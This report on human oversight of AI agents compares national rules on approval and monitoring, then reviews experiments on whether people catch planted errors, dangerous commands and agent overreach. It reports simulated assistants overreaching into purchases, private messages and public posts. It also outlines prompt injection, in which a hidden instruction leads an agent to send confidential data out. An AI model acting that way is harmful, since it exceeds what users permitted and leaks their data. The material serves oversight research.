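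The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives organisations a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary and, according to the Commission, adds no duties beyond those in the Act. Signatories outside the media commit to a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review before publication, but they do not have to document individual reviews. A utility whose officer approves notices without reading them would fail the test in the guidelines, but an inspector who saw only the written policy would not find out.

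The code's drafters write that a label informs people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Yet the European Commission, on its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, expects disclosure to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". A label can help a little with this. Reviewed text does not need one, so a labelled notice probably had no proper review, and a resident would be sensible to check it against another source. But the label does not show how often the agent is wrong.

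### Rules that require approval before release

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) requires a responsible individual to confirm before release that the facts are right, that the output suits its purpose and that they will stand behind it. This reviewer also answers for any errors they miss, and should honestly be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

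For a low-risk internal document, the reviewer can scan the output and verify only the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy citations. For repetitive work, such as converting scanned pages into text, the reviewer may only need to check a sample. For uses that the state flags as higher-risk, agencies have to describe the risks and the review in more detail.

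Agencies must write down what reviewers check and who gives final approval, but they can decide whether to keep a log of reviews. In many cases, sending or signing the document is enough. This avoids paperwork, but it only proves that somebody sent or signed the document. An officer who approves 200 replies a day could sincerely accept responsibility for each one without having had time to check any of them. Oregon says that a well-designed system gives reviewers citations and traceable sources, which would give her the information she needs to check the replies, but not necessarily enough time to do so.

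In its guide, the Government of Canada calls for a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes the state of a system, for example by sending, publishing or spending, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Correcting a typo on a web page meets both conditions. An automatic "we have received your message" email has little impact but can't be unsent, so on a strict reading a person has to confirm each one, though few departments are likely to do this.

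Canada also asks departments to plan how much oversight they need, who will provide it and how to handle reviewers' fatigue. By default, agents should only be able to read and draft, and departments should grant the power to send only for the step that needs it. The guide calls for a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot change. It also suggests having human experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and comparing the results, which would give a department some evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes.

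A second Canadian rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, binds departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive would not cover a press notice, because a press notice is not an administrative decision.

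The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant points, including high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Its examples of irreversible actions include "sending communications", which, taken literally, would require approval for every outgoing email.

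IMDA says more than Oregon or Canada about how approval should work. Requests should be short and make the risk clear, because people struggle to interpret long logs. The approver should be able to edit an agent's plan as well as accept or refuse it. For high-risk actions, organisations can require a written justification for approval or refusal. If no approver can be reached, the system should block the action by default. At the water utility, this would block both false alarms and correct warnings at three in the morning if nobody was available to approve them.

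Two companies in the framework apply it differently. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports, and subject specialists check the drafts for accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on them. The firm divides accountability among the specialists, the project owner, the developers and a risk team, whereas Oregon assigns it to one person. Tencent's coding agent needs an engineer's approval to modify files, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Shell commands are often riskier, yet engineers can approve them permanently for a project, but the agent's protections can require new approval if a later command looks suspicious.

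### Rules that accept monitoring or a single approval

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency announced an addendum on AI agents to the government's AI technical standard on 4 June (DTA, 2026). The government requires agencies to keep either a human in the loop, who approves what an agent does, or a human "on the loop", who observes the system as it runs autonomously and intervenes when needed. Agencies must also make a person accountable for the agents' decisions, even when the agents act autonomously over several steps.

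The addendum still calls for human review at key stages and a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. In its design rules, the Australian Government says agencies "should", rather than "must", maintain approvals for high-impact tools and make sure that agents can't bypass them. The distinction matters for an email to 40,000 customers, because people can only stop it if the system waits before sending.

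In return, the Australian Government requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs, measure how often the agents complete their tasks, and re-validate them periodically. That is a reasonable exchange if the tests resemble the agent's real work. The addendum does not specify a minimum success rate.

*AI Insights* (2026), guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers agents that staff build for themselves in ordinary office software. A manager or responsible officer should approve each agent in writing before activation. The agent should then be listed in an inventory, monitored and audited. The department says that agents must not make critical decisions without human expert insight, but it doesn't ask anyone to approve each output.

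The department suggests removing some permissions. It may be justifiable, for example, to forbid agents from sending automatic reports to a group email address, because the user cannot always know who belongs to the group. This takes no reviewer time and works every time. A single approval can go out of date. According to the guidance, a change in the underlying system can change an agent's behaviour, so an agent that a manager approved in March may behave differently in September.

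On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want continued human approval for high-impact actions, strict limits on what agents can access, and staged deployment.

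These agencies worry about attackers as well as mistakes. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document the agent reads and make it send confidential data to a stranger. A good accuracy record offers little reassurance against this, because an agent that has answered 10,000 questions correctly may still fail on one written to deceive it. This is a reason to keep requiring human approval for a few dangerous actions, even after tests have justified dropping it for others.

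### Briefings for senior officials

The European labelling rule does not cover internal briefings, and none of the guidance above has a separate standard for them. Intelligence agencies have detailed standards for what they send to senior officials, but wrote them for human analysts. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A reviewer could apply these standards to an AI-written briefing as well as checking its facts. If a draft changes "one source suggests" to "officials believe", it could mislead a minister even if every name and number is correct.

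The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) for the country's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The study covers "AI-enriched" intelligence, meaning assessments that draw on AI analysis. It recommends that readers without technical training be able to understand the final assessment, and that details of the system's performance and limitations be available to those who want them. That puts most of the burden on the analysts, since a minister with little time to read a briefing is unlikely to ask for the details.

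New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation wrote a test for regulators who issue licences and take enforcement action, but it would also suit briefings. An authorised person must make any decision that affects people's rights, and must be able to defend it independently of what the AI suggested, so "the system recommended it" is not a sufficient defence. This test is harder to pass than Oregon's, because people can accept responsibility for a conclusion they cannot explain.

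### Newsrooms

Under the EU's code of practice, media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their own review procedures to avoid the label, so they do not have to set up a second process. It is somewhat unclear whether this covers a newsroom that normally gives articles only a quick read, because the Commission's guidelines reject cursory approval but also let media companies rely on existing processes.

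Newsrooms' own rules can be stricter. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. Under that rule, a reviewer has to check an agent's draft against an independent source, however plausible it sounds, just as a reporter would check an anonymous tip. This is the check most likely to catch errors in fluent writing.

An arbitration ruling against the news site Politico in late 2025 shows that a promise of human oversight can be enforceable. Politico's contract with its journalists' union required advance notice of new AI tools and human oversight when the company used AI in newsgathering. Politico had published live AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The arbitrator ruled that capturing a live event in order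 to summarise and publish it was newsgathering, and that Politico had broken the contract. The journalists could bring the case because the requirement was in their contract rather than only in guidance.

### Where the rules disagree

The table compares the official rules. "Condition for relaxing it" means the circumstances in which an organisation may do less review or none.

| Rule | Trigger for review | Reviewer | Record kept | Condition for relaxing it |
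|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system; before anyone acts on a biometric match | Assigned overseers; two people for a match | None set in this article | Lower risk or autonomy |
| European Commission, Article 50(4) | Publishing AI text on a matter of public interest without a label | Someone who knows the subject, or an editor with power to reject | Under the code, a policy and a named responsible party | Label the text |
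| State of Oregon | Distribution or decision | A responsible individual | Written requirements; log optional | Repetitive work, where sampling may do |
| Government of Canada, agent guide | An action that changes a system's state | Staff assigned by the department | Log of actions and approvals | Low impact and trivially reversible |
| Canadian directive | Administrative decision at the two higher impact levels | The person who makes the final decision | Published impact assessment | Lower impact level |
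| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual action | Trained people with expertise in the subject | Logs; override rates and response times | Lower stakes |
| Australian Government | Key stages; irreversible or high-risk actions | A person in or on the loop | Auditable record of agents' actions | Agency may choose monitoring |
| *AI Insights* | Activation of the agent | Manager or responsible officer | Written approval and inventory entry | Monitoring replaces approval after activation |
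| Ministry for Regulation | Decision affecting rights, obligations or public trust | Authorised decision-maker | AI's part in the decision | Lower-risk tasks, such as checking forms for completeness |
| Joint cyber guidance, in Digital Watch's summary | High-impact action | A person | Continuous monitoring | Deployment in stages |

The rules differ mainly on whether a person must approve each post beforehand or can monitor the agent as it posts. Suppose the utility's agent posts an update every few minutes during a night of storms. Under Canada's guide, a person would have to confirm each post, since a wrong one could do harm and may be copied before anyone deletes it. An Australian agency could have a duty officer watch the feed and stop it if necessary. Under the British guidance, the manager's approval in the spring would cover the whole night, subject to monitoring. In the EU, the agent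 could post all night without a reviewer if every post carried a label.

Canada's position is the safest for a single post but could be the worst over a whole night, because a tired officer who has to confirm 80 posts will either delay them or stop reading them. Australia's position works if a wrong update does little harm in its first few minutes. An office could combine the two by letting the agent post repair times under supervision and holding anything about drinking water for approval. IMDA's checkpoints resemble this approach, although its list includes all communications and would need narrowing.

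Governments also disagree about what reviewers should look at. Australia wants agents to produce reasoning logs for human reviewers and suggests recording a model's step-by-step reasoning. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. If IMDA is right, a reviewer who finds the reasoning convincing may check the output less carefully than they should. Oregon's preference for citations and traceable sources seems safer, since a press officer can open the engineers' list and check whether Mill Street is on it.

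Several governments expect oversight to change with experience. Canada allows an agent's permissions to grow as confidence and experience grow, while IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. Neither sets an error rate or a number of trials that would justify the next step, so managers could expand an agent's permissions quickly or slowly and still claim to be following the guidance.

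### What written rules cannot show

These documents state what authorities require. They reveal breaches only through disputes such as Politico's, and they don't record how many organisations comply or how many errors compliant reviewers catch. Green found the same lack of evidence in the policies he surveyed in 2021.

Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional testing methods cannot easily deal with the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to establish that an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias, because someone who can define the bias may still accept a wrong street name. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal study, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context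 as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the utility decides how many replies each officer has to approve.

IMDA and New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation go further than most by telling organisations to check the reviewers as well as the AI. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'. An officer who spent four minutes on each notice in March but spends ten seconds in June has probably stopped reading them. These checks don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, which requires deliberately planting errors in the outputs they review. Oregon could test its own standard this way by counting how many faulty notices reviewers are willing to stand behind.

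## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Detection rates varied widely between experiments. In one, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while in a medical study human review removed nearly nine in ten serious errors. In most of the detailed experiments on AI agents, people checked code or computer commands, so a press office has to judge how far the results apply to notices, emails and briefings.

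### Silent defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles pre-release review. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to have a coding agent write six small functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass those checks before participants handed it over, but participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

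Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed every check.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%) and recognised another four but failed to repair them. A press officer only has to stop a bad notice, not rewrite it, so the fairer figure for her is the share of defects recognised, about 45%.

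Participants seldom knew when they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after missing an error as after catching one, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

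Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't establish that a minimum reading time would help.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for notices, the utility should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the pipe network rather than their experience with the agent.

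The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, a gap the researchers had not foreseen when they piloted the tasks. Detection rates in experiments like this one reflect the choice of errors as much as the reviewers' ability.

### How the checking failed

Laziness explains few of the misses, since participants did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. Usually they checked the wrong thing. In 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something that the requirements put at risk, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant looked at the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

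The choice of check matters. In one task, an agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a press officer who reads a notice twice for sense and spelling can still miss a wrong street name, because the name is spelled correctly and the sentence makes sense.

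Reviewers may briefly pay closer attention after seeing a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If this effect is real, an officer who has just caught a wrong date will read the next notice carefully, then relax after a single good one. But the lower figure comes from only six people, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Across all tasks, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

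### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested per-action approval with far more people. The test was part of its case for replacing most approval requests with a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could do no damage.

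The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Sampling error is small, about two percentage points either way. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it might also partly reflect which testers got that far, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

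The study's conditions could have made testers either less or more careful than they would be in their own work. They worked in an environment built for the study, with no code, customers or reputation of their own at stake, so careless approval had no consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and people usually take more care when they are being watched.

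Anthropic also sells the classifier that the study favours. An outsider might have picked different commands, though this is no reason to doubt the counts. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused during the study, so the comparison leaves out false alarms.

The 13.6% figure is good evidence about people clicking through routine requests in a project that isn't theirs, but much weaker evidence about an officer who reads one finished notice and will have to take the calls about any mistakes in it.

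### What people add to a classifier

When Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands, it blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and had refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

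Requiring both the classifier and a person to allow each command would stop 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so adding human approval of every command would stop six more.

People contributed so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%.

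Most of the shortfall came from reviewers' low overall detection rate. A reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that got past the classifier would have raised the combined rate to 95.6%. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the study used. If the 116 were a few commands repeated many times, the 5.2% reflects how people react to those few, and another selection could give a different overlap.

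An experiment on everyday office and travel tasks had disappointing results with an approach close to letting a model handle routine requests so that people could focus on suspicious ones.

### Purchases, messages and public posts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for and included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

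Thirty-four people had to approve or refuse every action. They let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the other 60%. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the tasks required, a rare measurement of false alarms. Each person spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

How often participants refused depended on the action. Only 7 of the 34 approved the public post, but 30 approved a telephone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Both are external actions, but the call sounds helpful. People seem to hesitate when a request makes it plain that something will become public, which is encouraging for a press office. They may be less cautious about an email that the agent describes as a routine confirmation.

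For a second group of 44 people, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. The participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, so having fewer decisions to make did not make them noticeably stricter.

Unlike approving a destructive command, an approval in this experiment is not always a mistake. Some people may have wanted a lounge pass. Participants were also spending imaginary money, and might have refused more often if it had been their own.

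### Medical notes and the problem of omissions

Most of the evidence on reviewing prose comes from medicine, where clinicians correct notes drafted by software. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up consultations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This 88% reduction is far better than any result in the experiments on code.

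It probably helped that a clinician can compare the note with her own memory of the consultation, so these reviewers, unlike the operators Bainbridge described, did not have to judge by plausibility alone. It probably also helped that a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a language model's errors tend to read smoothly.

A smaller study did involve fluent, invented text. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts of the notes that patients receive on leaving hospital and found one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the passage and the least experienced left it in. One error is not nearly enough to estimate a detection rate, but the result fits the finding about programmers' skill.

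The same audit found six drafts that left something out. *For the record* warns that reviewers may find omissions particularly hard to spot, because they have to notice that something is missing rather than correct something on the page. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions.

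But people also leave things out when they write the text themselves. In the hospital study, the same physicians had written notes by hand for the six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes lacked the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were minor. A written list of required contents should make serious omissions easier to catch. If every boil-water notice has to state the area, the start time and what residents should do, an officer can check for each item instead of having to notice an omission unaided.

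Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment in which press officers or policy advisers check an agent's briefing for planted errors. This gap is serious because an adviser may not be able to check a briefing against their own memory of events, as a clinician can, or by running a test, as a programmer can.

### Rare errors

Experiments on visual search have measured how much more often people miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned not to expect one and gave up looking sooner.

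The experiments on AI output differ greatly in how common the errors were.

| Experiment | What people checked | How common the errors were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *For the record* | Speech-recognition notes | 63.6% | 88% |
| Yan, approving every action | Everyday actions by an assistant | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | 2 in 6 silent, 2 in 6 visible | 39% of the silent defects |
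| Anthropic | Commands | One per session | 13.6% |

The detection rates follow the order that Wolfe and colleagues would predict. But the studies differ in their people, material and stakes, so the table can't show that rarity is the cause. The invented splint is a small counterexample, since most of the physicians removed it even though it was the only such passage in 50 drafts.

Still, an agent that makes a serious error in one notice out of 500 gives its reviewer far fewer errors to find than the code, the notes or the simulated day did. A press office that assumed a 60% detection rate for such an agent, based on Yan's result, would probably be too optimistic.

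*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that a person and an AI make a safe pair. It pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

Combining people with AI brought gains when the people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed them. The losses make sense if a person who is less accurate than the AI can overrule it, because she will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. They appeared in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks did better.

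Reviewing an output is a decision, so the losses found in these experiments may also occur in review. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, which by the same pattern should make losses more common. But these studies mostly measured average performance. A reviewer of drinking-water notices could make the wording of ten notices slightly worse and still be worth having if she stops the one that tells people unsafe water is safe.

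### Showing sources and explanations

Several research teams have tested ways to make people check AI answers better. Giving people sources seems to help, while explanations can make their checking worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered eight factual questions with help from an AI. The AI was wrong on half of them, which participants were not told. Its answers came with or without links to sources, and with or without an explanation. Participants could open the links but were told not to do their own searches.

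| What accompanied the AI's wrong answer | Share of people who still answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Sources and explanation | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Even the best of these results is poor, since guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, which made the task harder than confirming a street name. The ranking of the results is still useful. An explanation gave people another reason to believe a wrong answer, and adding one to the sources removed most of their benefit.

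In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT and could ask it for sources. In 11 instances, ChatGPT was wrong but the participant answered correctly, and in seven of these the participant had checked sources. In four other instances, participants checked sources but still accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For a notice about a burst main, "Mill Street, from line 14 of the incident log" meets that condition, but a paragraph on why the agent considers Mill Street the most likely location does not.

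### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call a step like this, which people can't complete without thinking, a cognitive forcing function. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in experiments where people make one decision at a time.

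Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which none of the three methods tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The 373 participants were judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The methods failed most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them more than reviewers who do.

For a long document, forming an independent judgement takes nearly as much work as writing the document. A minister's adviser cannot write her own version of a 20-page briefing before she opens the agent's, but she could take two minutes to write down the three facts she most expects to see and the figure she remembers from last month, then compare them with the draft. No study here tested that shortcut, so an office would have to try it and measure the result.

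### Reviewing plans and setting rules in advance

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a less demanding kind of forcing on prose. Their 214 participants did five writing tasks, including a library notice, a summary of product reviews, a tidied version of city-council minutes and a short news brief. For each task, an AI produced a plan and then a draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

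Before giving a final verdict, one group only clicked "Proceed". A second group picked a step of the plan and worked out the assumptions behind the AI's choice of that step. A third picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises.

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task feel harder. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a manager who lets staff choose their prompt could end up with the less effective one.

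Ghosh and colleagues planted flaws in the AI's approach to the task, and reviewers might respond differently to a single wrong fact in an otherwise sound draft. Each type of flaw also appeared in only one task, so the experiment cannot show which types the questions help people catch. Even so, a press office could easily use the question. An officer who asks what assumptions are behind the agent's plan may realise that it depends on the incident log being up to date.

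In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tried to improve plan review by changing how the plan looks. Six of the ten software practitioners they interviewed described skimming plans or cutting the review short. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues then built a tool that marks an agent's assumptions and decisions and lets developers comment on specific passages. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan with the tool and one in an ordinary chat.

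With the tool, the developers made 15 requests to correct or add required behaviour, compared with seven in the chat, and 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with six. Reviewing and revising a plan, including the agent's revision time, took an average of 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 minutes in the chat. The developers also reported that they trusted the planning process more and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short comprehension quiz. Felder and colleagues planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

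An agent may not follow a plan, even a good one. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 approved plans, then checked whether the code fulfilled the developers' own requests. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests with the tool and 11 of 18 without it. One implementation passed every test of the required behaviour but left out the planned web and mobile versions. An office that approves plans therefore still needs some check on the finished work.

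Rules set in advance did worse in Yan's experiment. A third group, of 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them later in the day. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Counting the actions their rules allowed or blocked automatically, this group stopped only 40% of the overreach.

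Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited extra participants for this group towards the end. But the result suggests "ask me first" adds little protection if the person nearly always says yes. "Never" is a safer rule than "ask me first" for actions an organisation never wants, such as emailing the whole customer list without notice.

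### Feedback and seeded errors

The most promising remedy may be to show reviewers what they missed. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three functions had done. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the share of cases in which they tested something relevant rose from 50% to 63%. They also became better at recognising a defect when the evidence was in front of them.

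Practice could explain part of this improvement, because every participant got the feedback. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly in the second half. Seeding errors is meant to create this suspicion. Although participants got better at finding errors, their average confidence in the tasks with silent defects hardly moved, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so they were no better at knowing when they had missed one.

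Research on visual search supports the same idea. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Brief retraining sessions with common targets and immediate feedback worked. Afterwards, people stayed more willing to report a target even when targets were rare again and they received no feedback. A press office could copy this with ten minutes of practice each morning on notices that contain plenty of known errors.

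Planting errors among real notices would test reviewers under more realistic conditions, but the errors need to resemble the agent's own. For financial briefs, *Counting the Bandages* used errors such as a figure from an old period, another company's figure and two swapped digits. The water utility's equivalents would be a street from last week's incident, a telephone number with two digits reversed and a repair time copied from another notice. The planted errors should include some omissions, since reviewers may find those hardest to catch. The publishing system also has to hold back every planted notice, even if the reviewer approves it, because the detection rates in these experiments suggest she will often miss the error.

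## How people approve agent actions in daily use

In daily use, people approve nearly every individual action an agent proposes, and many have set the agent to act without asking. They approve plans much less readily. Usage records cover far more people than any experiment, but they rarely show which approvals were mistakes, because nobody planted errors in the work. Nearly all the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools keep detailed logs.

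### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model, across Claude Code and the public API. Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own products.

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

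Anthropic's explanation is that people move from per-action approval to live monitoring with power to stop as they gain experience. In this account, beginners approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

But people also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. They interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Of these reasons, only making a correction clearly involves checking the work.

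The new and experienced users are also partly different people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people it disappointed had probably stopped using it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. In Claude Code, these users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, so counting interruptions alone would miss most of the pushback.

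People can object often and still miss serious errors. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. Yet an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in that code as in code written by people. Users presumably objected to faults they could see, and a program with a security hole can appear to work well. A press officer who sends back half of all drafts because of their tone could likewise miss wrong figures.

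### What the 73% and 0.8% figures measure

Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, each a single action such as reading a file or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude estimated from each call and its context, including the conversation so far, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they checked the method against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a message written by a person may be in the context only because the agent is moderating it.

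The 73% is therefore probably too high as a measure of direct human oversight of the agent. It also leaves out any later checks by staff that Claude couldn't see. Being "involved in some way" is also a much weaker standard than having approved the action.

Anthropic also could not link the calls into complete tasks. If the water utility's agent makes 124 lookups and edits in each task and then emails the press list, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, even though every task ends with an irreversible action. Agents that make many calls count for more in the sample, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can undo most edits. An office that uses agents mainly to write to the public will probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

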